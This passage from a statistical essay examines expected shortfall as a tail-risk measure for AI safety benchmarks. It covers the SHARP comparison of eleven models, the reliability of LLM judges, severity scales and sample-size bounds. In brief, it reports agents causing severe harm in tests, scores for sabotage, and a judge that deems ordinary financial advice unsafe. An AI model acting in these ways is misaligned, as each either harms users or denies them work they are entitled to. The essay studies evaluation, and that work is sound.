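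A more troubling consequence, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, is that a risk-averse agent of this kind will sometimes accept a loss to avoid free information. In the filter example, an evaluator who uses expected shortfall prefers Q, at 6, to P, at 10, before learning whether the filter will block a request. The evaluator switches to P on learning that it won't, and the choice makes no difference if it will. An evaluator who expects to learn the answer can therefore foresee ending up with P and an overall expected shortfall of 10, and would accept up to 4 extra points of harm on every request to avoid being told.

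Buchak replies that each preference is appropriate to the information available at the time, and that neither point of view is better. Ahmed finds this hard to accept, because the agent knows in advance that either answer will make the information seem worth having. The problem is less serious for an institution than for a person, because evaluators can commit in advance to one set of requests and one model. They still have to justify the set they choose.

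*Buchak on risk and rationality III*, a 2014 post, raises a different worry, that the agent's preferences among actions no longer match the agent's own estimates of the actions' value. That mismatch would be decisive for an evaluator who defines safety as low expected harm.

*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) criticises Buchak's theory for violating a weaker principle called Betweenness, under which anyone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. Expected shortfall violates it too. In an earlier example, two models each had an expected shortfall of 5, but choosing between them at random for each request gave 6.25. A regulator with a limit of 5 would approve each model but reject a service that chose between them at random. The same paper also objects that neither expected utility nor Buchak's theory allows attitudes to risk to vary with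 the stakes. Evaluators may well want that freedom if they are relaxed about mild rudeness and cautious about weapons.

### Nothing below the cutoff, neutrality above it

Even someone who accepts all of Buchak's theory has two reasons to hesitate over expected shortfall. The first is that harm below the cutoff doesn't affect it. A model that scores 10 on 5% of outputs and 0 on the rest has an expected shortfall of 10 at t = 0.05. A model that scores 10 on every output has the same expected shortfall, even though it causes twenty times as much harm.

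Within the tail, expected shortfall is an ordinary average and involves no aversion to risk. This is why Model C, with its rare catastrophes, and Model D, with its trivial faults, have the same expected shortfall at t = 0.05. Anyone who favors the measure because they dislike extreme outcomes has to explain why they would give extra weight to the worst 5% of outputs but no further weight to the most severe outputs within that 5%.

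Bassett and colleagues describe a smoother alternative. For harm scores, it is the expected worst score among m independent outputs, and its distortion function is g(s) = 1 − (1 − s)^m. For m = 1,000, Model C's value is about 9.5 and Model D's is about 1.0. Minor and common harms still have some effect, and readers may find "the worst of a thousand outputs" easier to picture than a tail average. However, choosing m raises the same difficulty as choosing t, because m must be large enough for the catastrophe to have a reasonable chance of appearing.

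### Outputs, users and days

So far the tail has consisted of single outputs, but theories of risk aversion are about the final results of a choice. Buchak stresses that risk weights apply to final outcomes and can't be applied directly to a gamble within a gamble. A harm score often summarizes such a gamble. A judge might give instructions for a weapon a score of 100 because they have a 1% chance of causing a harm of 10,000. If 20% of a model's outputs are like this and the rest are harmless, the expected shortfall of the scores at t = 0.05 is 100, while the expected shortfall of the eventual harm is 0.002 × 10,000/0.05 = 400. The mean is 20 either way, so the difference matters only to evaluators who use expected shortfall.

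For a widely used model, the tail of outputs may not involve much uncertainty either. If a model produces a million outputs a day, the worst 1% are 10,000 outputs that people will receive. Giving them more weight mainly expresses concern for the users who fare worst. Ahmed mentions a similar analogy between the possible futures of one person and the members of a population, in which risk aversion corresponds to putting fairness above individual welfare. Concern for the worst-off users may be a good reason to use expected shortfall, but it is a different reason from caution about an uncertain future.

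A developer worried about disasters should consider the total harm over a period instead. If each of the million daily outputs fails independently with probability 0.0001, there are about 100 failures a day, and the worst 1% of days average about 128. Now suppose every output fails on one day in 10,000, perhaps because of a faulty update, and none fails on any other day. The daily mean is still 100, but the worst 1% of days average 0.0001 × 1,000,000/0.01 = 10,000 failures.

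The expected shortfall of a single output at t = 0.01 is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 in both cases, so it can't distinguish steady, scattered failures from a total collapse. Because expected shortfall is subadditive, the expected shortfall of the daily total is at most a million times this figure, or 10,000. It reaches that limit when all the outputs fail together, but is far below it when they fail independently. A larger test would not necessarily help, because on almost any day the model that collapses would produce no failures.

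Both cases lead to an expected one million failures over 10,000 days. Whether the collapse is worse depends on the harm. A million faulty medical answers in one day could overwhelm hospitals that would cope with 100 a day, but developers may notice and fix a sudden collapse sooner than a low, steady rate of failure. An evaluator who knows how much worse the concentrated harm is could score whole days accordingly and average the scores. The main objection therefore applies to days as well as outputs, and the tail average is most useful to evaluators who can't agree on how to score the harm.

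### Limiting the tail and reporting the mean

In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) give a principled reason for evaluators to combine the mean and expected shortfall rather than choose one. They consider a regulator who never rates a total as safer when its parts have their worst outcomes together than when they don't, provided the risk of each part stays the same. With the size of the tail fixed in advance, they prove that any measure with this property depends only on the mean and expected shortfall of the total, and never falls when expected shortfall rises and the mean stays the same.

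One such rule is to set a limit on expected shortfall and choose the option with the best mean among those that meet it. Bassett and colleagues interpret this as a regulatory constraint on someone who is otherwise neutral about risk. In a safety evaluation, it would mean rejecting any model whose expected shortfall exceeds the limit and ranking the rest by mean harm. Unlike a rule based on expected shortfall alone, it distinguishes a model that scores 10 on every output from one that scores 10 on only 5% of outputs.

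Another option is a weighted average of the two measures, which Han and colleagues show is the only coherent form. With equal weights and t = 0.05, harm in the tail counts 10.5 times as much as it does in the mean, and all other harm counts half as much. All harm still counts, but someone has to choose the weights as well as t. A limit is easier to explain and prevents a low mean from offsetting an unacceptable tail.

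The compromise has some of the same problems as expected shortfall. With a limit of 11 at t = 0.05, Model P passes and Model Q fails, although P's mean harm is more than three times as high. Once the filter blocks half of the requests, both pass and Q ranks first. The compromise also can't distinguish Models C and D unless the limit applies to a tail smaller than 1%. At t = 0.001, a limit of 5 would exclude C and admit D. To account for failures that happen together, the limit also has to apply to daily totals. A limit of 1,000 failures per day, averaged over the worst 1% of days, would admit the model with independent failures and exclude the one that collapses.

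## What the harm score must mean: the SHARP comparison of eleven models

Because expected shortfall is an average, it treats the step from 3 to 4 as the same amount of harm as the step from 8 to 9. Value at risk doesn't require this assumption because it is a quantile, a single score chosen by its rank. Stretching part of the scale can change that score but not which output it belongs to.

Suppose two models each have two outputs in their tails, with harm scored from 0 to 1. The first model's outputs score 0.90 and 0.90, and the second's score 0.99 and 0.75. The first model has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.87. Replacing every score h with −log(1 − h), using natural logarithms, keeps the outputs in the same order, but the first model's average becomes 2.30 and the second's 3.00, so the second model now looks worse.

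Evaluators can check for this problem without choosing a scale, by testing for first-order dominance within the tail. They sort each model's tail scores from worst to mildest and compare the two lists position by position. If one model's score is at least as high at every position, its expected shortfall is at least as high on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If each model is higher at some position, as in the example, the ranking depends on the scale.

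### How SHARP scores a response

SHARP, which Abhishek and colleagues published in January 2026, shows how many choices can go into a harm score. The researchers gave eleven models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and collected one response per prompt from each model. Some of the prompts came from BBQ, an established test of bias in question answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 served as judges. The researchers did not tell the judges which model had written each response, but two of the judges were also among the eleven models tested.

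Each judge answered yes/no questions and gave severity ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers rescaled the answers to a 0–1 scale and combined them into four scores for bias, fairness (unequal treatment of groups within the response), ethics, and epistemic reliability (whether the claims are sound). The bias score gives intensity a weight of 65% and the number of affected categories 35%, and explicit or intersectional bias can raise the result by up to half. Abhishek and colleagues describe these weights as value judgements and say other evaluators could reasonably set them differently.

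SHARP merges the three judges' scores with a formula whose result lies between their average and their maximum. If two judges give a response 0 and the third gives it 0.9, the merged score is 0.68, whereas the average is 0.30.

The last step combines the four dimensions. With scores h₁ to h₄, the any-harm score is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

and the cumulative log-risk is the sum of the four values of −log(1 − h). Scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.5, for example, give an any-harm score of 0.8 and a log-risk of 1.61. SHARP's main metric is the expected shortfall of the log-risk at t = 0.05, which averages the worst 45 or so of the 901 prompts.

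The any-harm score would be the probability of at least one harm if the four scores were probabilities of independent events, which Abhishek and colleagues don't claim. In their data the scores rise and fall together, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.89 depending on the model, so one prejudiced answer can add to the log-risk on several dimensions. They defend the formula by noting that the correlations are much weaker among the worst 5% of prompts. But selecting prompts for a high total weakens the correlations by itself, because a prompt with a low score on one dimension only gets into the worst 5% if it scores highly on another.

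### The results for eleven models

The table lists the models in order of mean log-risk. The last column, which is not in SHARP, gives the share of total log-risk that comes from the worst 5% of prompts, calculated as t × ES(t) divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean log-risk | ES of log-risk (95% interval) | ES of any-harm score | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.157 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 0.772 | 54% |
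| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 0.965 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 0.962 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) | 0.971 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) | 0.967 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 0.984 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) | 0.994 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 0.994 | 22% |
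| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) | 0.995 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) | 0.998 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 0.998 | 19% |

The researchers used a method called the bootstrap to find out which differences might be due to the choice of prompts. They drew 901 prompts with replacement from the original set 10,000 times, and recalculated every model's expected shortfall for each sample. This separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models (80%). The remaining pairs are mostly close neighbours, so Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting the models into risk tiers rather than ranking them strictly.

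A model that refuses or deflects a sensitive question gets a low log-risk. SHARP doesn't measure helpfulness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is useful as well as safe.

### Whether the means hid anything

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk. The published figures give little support for this. The comparisons in the next three paragraphs are not in SHARP but can be calculated from its tables.

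Ranking the models by expected shortfall instead of the mean swaps only two adjacent models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the rank correlation is 0.99. The intervals for these two models overlap widely, so the swap may be due to chance in which prompts were used. Changing the tail fraction t from 0.05 to 0.1 or 0.025 also swaps one pair, so the choice between expected shortfall and the mean affected the ranking no more than the choice of t.

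No two of the eleven models have similar means but a twofold difference in expected shortfall. Wherever one model's expected shortfall is more than double another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. In 51 of the 55 pairs, the means differ by a larger factor than the expected shortfalls do. For example, the highest mean is about 13.7 times the lowest, while the highest expected shortfall is 5.0 times the lowest.

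gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth by both the mean and expected shortfall, and the bootstrap showed no clear difference between their expected shortfalls. SHARP nevertheless presents them as an example of a "decision flip", in which two models with nearly the same mean change order when ranked by their tails.

The two rankings agree because the models that did worse on typical prompts also did worse on the hardest ones. If harm were rarer than the tail fraction, the rankings would have to agree. Here they could have differed, since the worst 5% of prompts account for between 19% and 54% of the log-risk. With another set of models, they might.

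Abhishek and colleagues emphasise absolute gaps between models, which are larger in the tail. The safest and riskiest models differ by 6.7 points in expected shortfall and 2.0 in the mean. But tail averages are larger than overall means, so wider gaps between them are not evidence that comparing means misses something.

Their analysis of what causes the worst results is more convincing. Epistemic reliability has the highest mean score of the four dimensions for every model, but in the tail, bias contributes the most for eight of the eleven. The contrast is clearest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epistemic problems are its most common fault, but they contribute the least to its worst prompts, at 18%, while bias contributes 35%. A developer who looked only at the means might work on the wrong problem. The researchers applied the logarithm, which gives extra weight to scores near 1, to the tail contributions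 but not to the mean scores, and this may explain part of the contrast.

SHARP also suggests excluding models whose expected shortfall is above a limit, regardless of their mean scores. A limit of 4 would admit the first five models in the table, but so would a limit of 0.6 on the mean. Only a limit between 3.50 and 3.78 would admit a set of models that no limit on the mean could, because it would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

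### A reversal in SHARP's own figures

Apart from a small correction near the top of the scale, the log-risk is −log(1 − h), where h is the any-harm score. It puts prompts in the same order as the any-harm score and changes only the spacing. Yet the two scales rank Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B differently. Qwen has the lower expected shortfall by the any-harm score (0.967 against 0.971), but Gemini has the lower one by log-risk (3.87 against 3.90). The difference is well within the margin of error, but the reversal is of the same kind as in the example with 0.99 and 0.75.

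The choice of scale has a much larger effect on how far apart the models seem. The riskiest model's expected shortfall is 1.3 times the safest model's on the any-harm scale and 5.0 times on the log-risk scale. Abhishek and colleagues prefer the log-risk because any-harm scores bunch up near 1, where they no longer distinguish models. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the log-risk is proportional to harm.

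The researchers call both scores "ordinally meaningful", which means that only the order of the numbers can be trusted, and they state their assumption that the judges' ten-point ratings are equally spaced. But an average depends on that spacing. If only the order counts, the claim that one model's tail is four times as bad as another's has no meaning.

The spacing can be arbitrary because it depends on a small constant that the researchers chose. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so they add 0.000001 before taking it, which limits each dimension to about 13.8. A score of 0.90 contributes 2.3 to the log-risk, 0.99 contributes 4.6 and 1 contributes 13.8, so the last hundredth of the scale adds four times as much as the first nine tenths. If the researchers had added 0.000000001 instead, each score of 1 would have contributed 20.7. With 45 prompts in the tail, a single such score would then have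 raised a model's expected shortfall by another 0.15, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B.

### Judges can agree on the order and disagree on the level

Abhishek and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on the judges by leaving out one at a time. Leaving out GPT-5.1 didn't change the ranking. Leaving out either of the other two judges gave a rank correlation of 0.89 with the original ranking, on a measure based on the number of pairs in reversed order. This means that three of the 55 pairs of models switched order. Removing either of those judges therefore changed the ranking more than switching between the mean and expected shortfall, which reversed one pair.

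This test concerns the order of the models, but a judge can get the order right and still give scores that are far off. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) found this for ratings of workplace tasks. It compared 33 configurations of language-model judges with 4,501 ratings by people who reported experience in the relevant job, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 7 or more counted as acceptable. Every configuration ranked pairs of responses better than chance, but the share of responses they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.23 points lower than the workers did on average. These ratings measure quality, not harm, but the level of harm is no easier to score correctly.

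If a judge is uniformly too strict, the models' ranking by expected shortfall stays the same, because shifting or rescaling all the scores by a constant changes every model's expected shortfall in the same way. But a fixed limit on expected shortfall would then be stricter than intended.

Uneven strictness does more damage. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether responses were safe. The judges largely agreed on requests involving violence, self-harm and crime. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, called most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. With such a judge, ordinary financial advice could fill the tail of a graded benchmark that mixed both kinds of request.

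Evidence is mixed on whether judges can grade severity as well as separate safe from unsafe. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which covers several languages, a judge agreed with human annotators consistently better on safe-or-unsafe labels than on finer grades. But in *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges and three people scored 80 samples from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. Some tests of graded scales don't check the grades. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health conversations with a five-level severity scale, two experts checked 100 dialogues but only said whether each was harmful. Even on that simpler question, their chance-corrected agreement with the judge was only fair.

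Psychologists have a standard tool for ratings whose steps may be uneven, the Rasch model. Instead of assuming that the steps are equal, it estimates them from the data. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a version with four components to hate speech:

log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here P(k) is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to agree with the question, α is how strict the rater's standard for hatefulness is, and τₖ is the threshold between answers k − 1 and k. In a working scale, the thresholds increase with k, so a comment must be more hateful for a rater to choose "strongly agree" than "agree".

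Nine language models rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions, from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The scale fitted to the models' answers ranked the comments much as a scale fitted to human answers did, with a correlation of 0.92. The scales differed at the severe end, where the models agreed that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide only when it was far more severe than humans required. The models' thresholds for these three questions were also out of order. These results are troubling for expected shortfall, which relies entirely on the severe end. The models still agreed closely with one another on most questions, including the one about violence, so agreement between judges does not show that a scale works.

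*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same kind of model for benchmark scores. It warns that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced can reverse the estimated effects, and that more data will not correct the error. A Rasch scale removes that assumption, but its unit is the log-odds of choosing one answer over another. Raters are much more inclined to call a comment hateful if it scores two points higher on that scale, but the difference doesn't measure how much more damage the comment does.

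### Errors collect in the tail

Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 outputs from 0 to 100 and uses t = 0.01, so the tail contains ten outputs. If the judge wrongly gives a harmless output 100 instead of 0, the mean rises by 100/1,000 = 0.1 and expected shortfall rises by up to 100/10 = 10. Expected shortfall rises by the full 10 if the output that drops out of the tail scored 0.

When harmful outputs are rarer than t, this error distorts both measures by the same percentage. When minor harm is common, it distorts expected shortfall more. For example, if the mean is 20 and the ten tail outputs score 50 each, the error raises the mean by 0.5% and expected shortfall by 10%.

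Small random errors in the judge's scores also inflate expected shortfall. Suppose every output of a model deserves a score of 20, and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. In a large sample the errors cancel in the mean, which stays at 20. Expected shortfall at t = 0.01 averages only the scores with the largest upward errors, so it comes to 33.3 even though no output is more harmful than the others.

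Judges differ greatly in how consistently they score the same transcript. While developing Bloom, Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied considerably, especially for the highest-scoring transcripts, which are the ones that expected shortfall uses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a study of ratings for general response quality, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same response.

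False alarms are a particular problem when real failures are rare. For *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that take spoken input, people checked a judge's labels on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the dangerous topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. If the same error rates held where one response in 1,000 is unsafe, the judge would raise about 140 false alarms for each unsafe response it caught. Most of the worst-scoring 5% of responses would then be refusals.

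A judge's ratings of severe harm may also be wrong more often than they seem. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer, and some of its tests are built from the scenarios that led to the most severe harm in earlier runs. In one set of these tests, an automated evaluator found harmful behaviour in 93.3% of scenarios, and human reviewers confirmed it in 56.7%. In three other sets, the confirmed rate was 10 to 20 percentage points below the automated one. To confirm a case, the reviewers also required the evaluator to have understood the user's intent and the agent's reasoning, so some of the rejected cases may still have been harmful.

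Evaluators can correct false alarms with fairly little work because the tail is small. In SHARP it holds about 45 responses per model, or roughly 500 in total, which people could read and rescore. If the new scores are accurate, a model's average cannot exceed the sample's true expected shortfall, which is the average of the 45 responses that are really the worst. But it can be lower, because any catastrophes the judge overlooked are still among the other 856 responses. To find those, a second judge or a person would have to check responses outside the tail.

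### Severity scales with a ceiling

A graded scale also needs enough room at the top to separate the worst outputs by severity, and many recent scales have little. The top level of the seven-point scale in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which covers personal advice, includes death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin. That may be adequate for advice to one person. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, reserves 7 to 10 out of 10 for lethal or catastrophic consequences, so the scores for a single death and the death of a city's population can differ by at most three points. It uses these scores to calculate an "Average Harm Severity". The scores also describe the intent behind a request rather than the response, so they cannot distinguish a vague answer from a detailed plan.

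In *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) graded extremist content from 0 (a refusal) to 4 (recruitment, fundraising and the planning of attacks). Instructions for a bombing therefore get the same score as a call for donations. One of the examples they gave the judge for level 4 is a two-sentence appeal to join a resistance movement, with no practical information. However, they plot how often each model produces content at each level instead of averaging the levels, so the levels only need to be in the right order. They acknowledge that assigning the levels is subjective.

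SHARP's logarithm spreads out scores close to 1, but it does not solve the ceiling problem, because two responses that the judges give the same top rating still have the same logarithm.

Other scales measure something besides severity. On Bloom's scale, a blatant act of sabotage with trivial consequences can score 10. Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge that Gupta and colleagues tested, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts and agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale. This gives some support for using the rate of scores of 7 or more, but it is little evidence about the distance between a 9 and a 10.

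OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses four levels that combine the potential severity of harm with its likelihood. The paper roughly defines the lowest level to include anything with an extremely low likelihood of harm, and the highest to include anything whose worst case is severe. An answer with a tiny chance of contributing to mass deaths fits both definitions, even though this is the case that most needs a clear rule when assessing catastrophic risks.

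The simplest solution is to measure severity in natural units, though harm to people rarely has them. Eshra and colleagues study models that produce uncontrollably long responses, and measure severity by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model generates. A response of 10,000 tokens is twice as long as one of 5,000, so the average over the worst 5% is a meaningful length, which a developer can convert into computing costs.

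### Scoring catastrophes

To average the harm of catastrophic outputs, an evaluator needs a scale that is proportional to harm and extends far enough to cover the worst cases. People find it hard to choose between 400,000 and 600,000 on such a scale. The evaluator could instead define levels that each represent ten times as much harm as the one before, ask the judge to choose a level, and convert it to an amount of harm before averaging. The judge could separately estimate how likely the output is to lead to that harm.

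Converting severity levels to amounts of harm before averaging can change which model looks worse. Suppose a scale has seven levels, worth 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000. All ten outputs in Model X's tail are at level 5, while Model Y's tail has nine at level 4 and one at level 7. Averaging the levels makes X look worse, at 5 against 4.3. Averaging the harm gives 10,000 for X and (9 × 1,000 + 1,000,000)/10 = 100,900 for Y, which is about ten times as bad.

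Such a scale makes the result very sensitive to the judge's errors. If Y's worst output belongs at level 6 instead of 7, its expected shortfall drops from 100,900 to 10,900, about the same as X's. If the judge mistakes one harmless output in 1,000 for a level 7, the expected shortfall at t = 0.01 can rise by as much as 100,000. A low ceiling limits the effect of such mistakes, but only by treating real catastrophes as much milder than they are. With a scale of this kind, people therefore have to check every output at the top levels, and evaluators should report the number of such outputs alongside any average.

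On such a scale, the mean also reflects the catastrophe. If Y's ten tail outputs come from a sample of 1,000 and the other 990 are all at level 1, the tail accounts for 99.9% of the total harm, and expected shortfall at t = 0.01 is almost exactly 100 times the mean.

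## How many outputs an estimate needs

Evaluators estimate expected shortfall from a sample of scored outputs, but the estimate uses only the worst fraction t of the scores. With 1,000 outputs and t = 0.01, it averages ten scores, while the mean uses all 1,000.

### Averaging the worst scores in the sample

The ordinary method treats the sample as the whole distribution. The evaluator sorts the n scores, adds up the worst n × t of them and divides by n × t. If n × t is not a whole number, the last score included is weighted by the fractional part. For the ten scores used earlier, which range from 0 to 9, and t = 0.25, n × t is 2.5, so the estimate is (9 + 3 + 0.5 × 2)/2.5 = 5.2. For SHARP's 901 prompts and t = 0.05, n × t is 45.05, so the 46th-worst prompt gets a weight of 0.05.

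This estimate is never too high on average, and it is often too low. For any fixed threshold x, the sample version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is correct on average. But the calculation uses whichever threshold makes the expression smallest in that sample, which pulls the estimate down.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a simple formula for the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. In a large sample it is approximately

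SD[max(H, q)]/(t × √n)

where SD is the standard deviation and q is the value at risk. With the threshold at q, expected shortfall is the average of q + max(0, H − q)/t over all outputs, and the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n. Replacing max(0, H − q) by max(H, q) only adds a constant, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Small errors in the estimate of q matter little because the expression is at its minimum there.

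Model B scores 100 on 0.5% of outputs, 1 on 50% and 0 otherwise. At t = 0.01, q is 1 and the true expected shortfall is 50.5. The larger of H and 1 is 100 with probability 0.005 and 1 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 99 × √(0.005 × 0.995), or about 6.98. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error of the expected shortfall estimate is 6.98/(0.01 × 31.6), or about 22. The mean harm is 1.0, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.22. The standard error is therefore about 44% of the true value for expected shortfall and 22% for the mean.

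All of the error in the expected shortfall estimate comes from the number of catastrophes in the sample. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains five on average, and each one adds 9.9 points to the estimate. With two catastrophes the estimate is 20.8, and with eight it is 80.2. There is about a one in eight chance that the estimate is 20.8 or lower, and about the same chance that it is 80.2 or higher.

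Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 19,000 outputs, compared with about 5,000 for the mean. Those 19,000 outputs would contain roughly 100 catastrophes. When equally severe catastrophes that are rarer than t account for nearly all of the expected shortfall, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of catastrophes observed, whatever the value of t, so a 10% error takes about 100 catastrophes. For a catastrophe that occurs once in a million outputs, that would take about 100 million outputs.

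The formula has two conditions that safety benchmarks can easily violate. One is that the outputs are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each, and the prompt alone determines the harm. The 1,000 outputs then contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, so the standard error for Model B is 70 instead of 22.

The other condition concerns ties. Chen and colleagues assume continuous scores. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* has a similar result for scores that take a limited number of values, provided that the cutoff lies strictly inside a group of equal scores. If it lies at the edge of a group, the errors no longer follow a normal distribution. Model B has this problem at t = 0.005, because that is exactly its probability of a catastrophe. The true expected shortfall is 100, the highest value an estimate can take, so any error is an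 underestimate. With 1,000 outputs, the estimate averages about 83.

### Failures that never appear

Model C scores 100 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, so its expected shortfall at t = 0.001 is 10. A sample of 1,000 outputs cannot give an estimate near 10, because the estimate is the score of the single worst output, which is either 0 or 100. About 90% of samples (0.9999^1,000) contain no failure. In these samples the estimate is 0, and so is its estimated standard error, because every score is the same. In the other 10% or so, the estimate is 100.

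Resampling doesn't help either, because the bootstrap, which SHARP uses for its intervals, can't draw a failure that the original sample lacks. If the sample contains no failures, an evaluator who applies the formulas correctly will report "0, with a standard error of 0" but will have learned almost nothing about the tail.

A sample without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If each output fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n, or approximately exp(−np). This falls below 5% once np exceeds about 3, so with 95% confidence the failure probability is at most about 3/n.

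To turn this into a limit on expected shortfall, the evaluator also needs a maximum score, M. In the worst case, failures have probability 3/n and all of them score M. If 3/n is no more than t, the approximate 95% upper bound is

ES(t) ≤ 3M/(nt)

With M = 100, n = 10,000 and t = 0.001, the bound is 300/10 = 30. It should be well above Model C's true figure of 10, because 10,000 outputs from Model C contain no failure 37% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 would take 300,000 outputs with no failures. If n × t is less than 3, the bound is M, and the sample provides no information about expected shortfall.

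The same reasoning works when the sample contains minor harm. If the highest observed score is b, scores above b have a probability of at most about 3/n, and the bound becomes b + 3(M − b)/(nt). If an evaluator tests 1,000 outputs from Model A, which never scores above 2, the bound at t = 0.01 is 2 + 3 × 98/10 = 31.4. The sample can't establish that Model A's true figure is 2, but it is enough to show that Model A is safer than Model B, whose figure is 50.5.

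### Why a bound needs a maximum score

Without a maximum score, or some assumption that replaces it, no amount of data gives an upper bound on expected shortfall. Suppose a failure has probability 0.00001 and a score of S. It is absent from 10,000 outputs about 90% of the time, but it adds 0.01 × S to expected shortfall at t = 0.001. That is 10,000 points if S is a million and 10 million points if S is a billion. A sample without the failure looks the same in both cases, so any finite limit calculated from it is too low if S is large enough.

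Statisticians can replace the maximum score with an assumption about how quickly large scores become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives a bound for scores that have no maximum but are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, roughly meaning that their tail probabilities fall at least as fast as those of a normal or an exponential distribution. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavier tails, using an estimator that truncates extreme scores, but requires a bounded moment, meaning a limit on the average of some power of the scores.

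These assumptions are hard to justify for catastrophic harm. A sample with no catastrophes gives no direct evidence about how severe one would be, and the number of people harmed in disasters often has a heavy tail.

Most benchmarks avoid the difficulty because their judges use a scale with a top score, but the bound then applies to the scores and not to the harm they represent. On the scale from the previous section that extends to 1,000,000, a clean sample of 10,000 outputs gives a bound of 300,000 at t = 0.001, instead of 30. A scale that extends far enough to represent catastrophes therefore makes them much harder to rule out by sampling.

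### Distribution-free bounds

The zero-failure bound is a simple case of a method that works for any sample. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, set out the general version:

1. From the sorted scores, calculate a lower limit for the distribution function F(x) that holds at every x with, say, 95% confidence.
2. Assign whatever probability is left over at the top to the maximum score.
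3. Calculate the expected shortfall of this pessimistic distribution.

This gives an upper bound on the true expected shortfall, whatever the shape of the distribution. The limit in the first step can come from several statistical results, which differ greatly in how well they handle the tail.

The best known is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. In its one-sided form, with 95% confidence, the sample's distribution function exceeds the true one by no more than

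ε = √(ln 20/(2n))

at any score. The pessimistic distribution therefore takes a fraction ε of outputs from the mild end of the sample and gives them the maximum score. With 1,000 outputs, ε is 0.039. At t = 0.01 that is enough to fill the entire tail, so the bound is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, even if every observed output scored 0.

The DKW bound is informative only when ε is smaller than t, which takes about 15,000 outputs at t = 0.01 and 1.5 million at t = 0.001. The zero-failure bound needs only 300 and 3,000 outputs, respectively. Even with 100,000 outputs from Model B, 500 of them catastrophic, the DKW bound at t = 0.01 is about 89. The usual one-sided 95% limit, which is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, is 54.

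The DKW inequality is looser than it needs to be because it makes the same allowance for sampling error everywhere, although a sample locates the ends of a distribution much more precisely than the middle. With 1,000 outputs and continuous scores, the true value of F has a standard deviation of about 0.016 at the middle score and about 0.001 at the highest. The Berk–Jones method accounts for this difference and makes a much smaller allowance in the tail. Snell and colleagues also developed a truncated version that ignores the low scores, which are irrelevant to expected shortfall.

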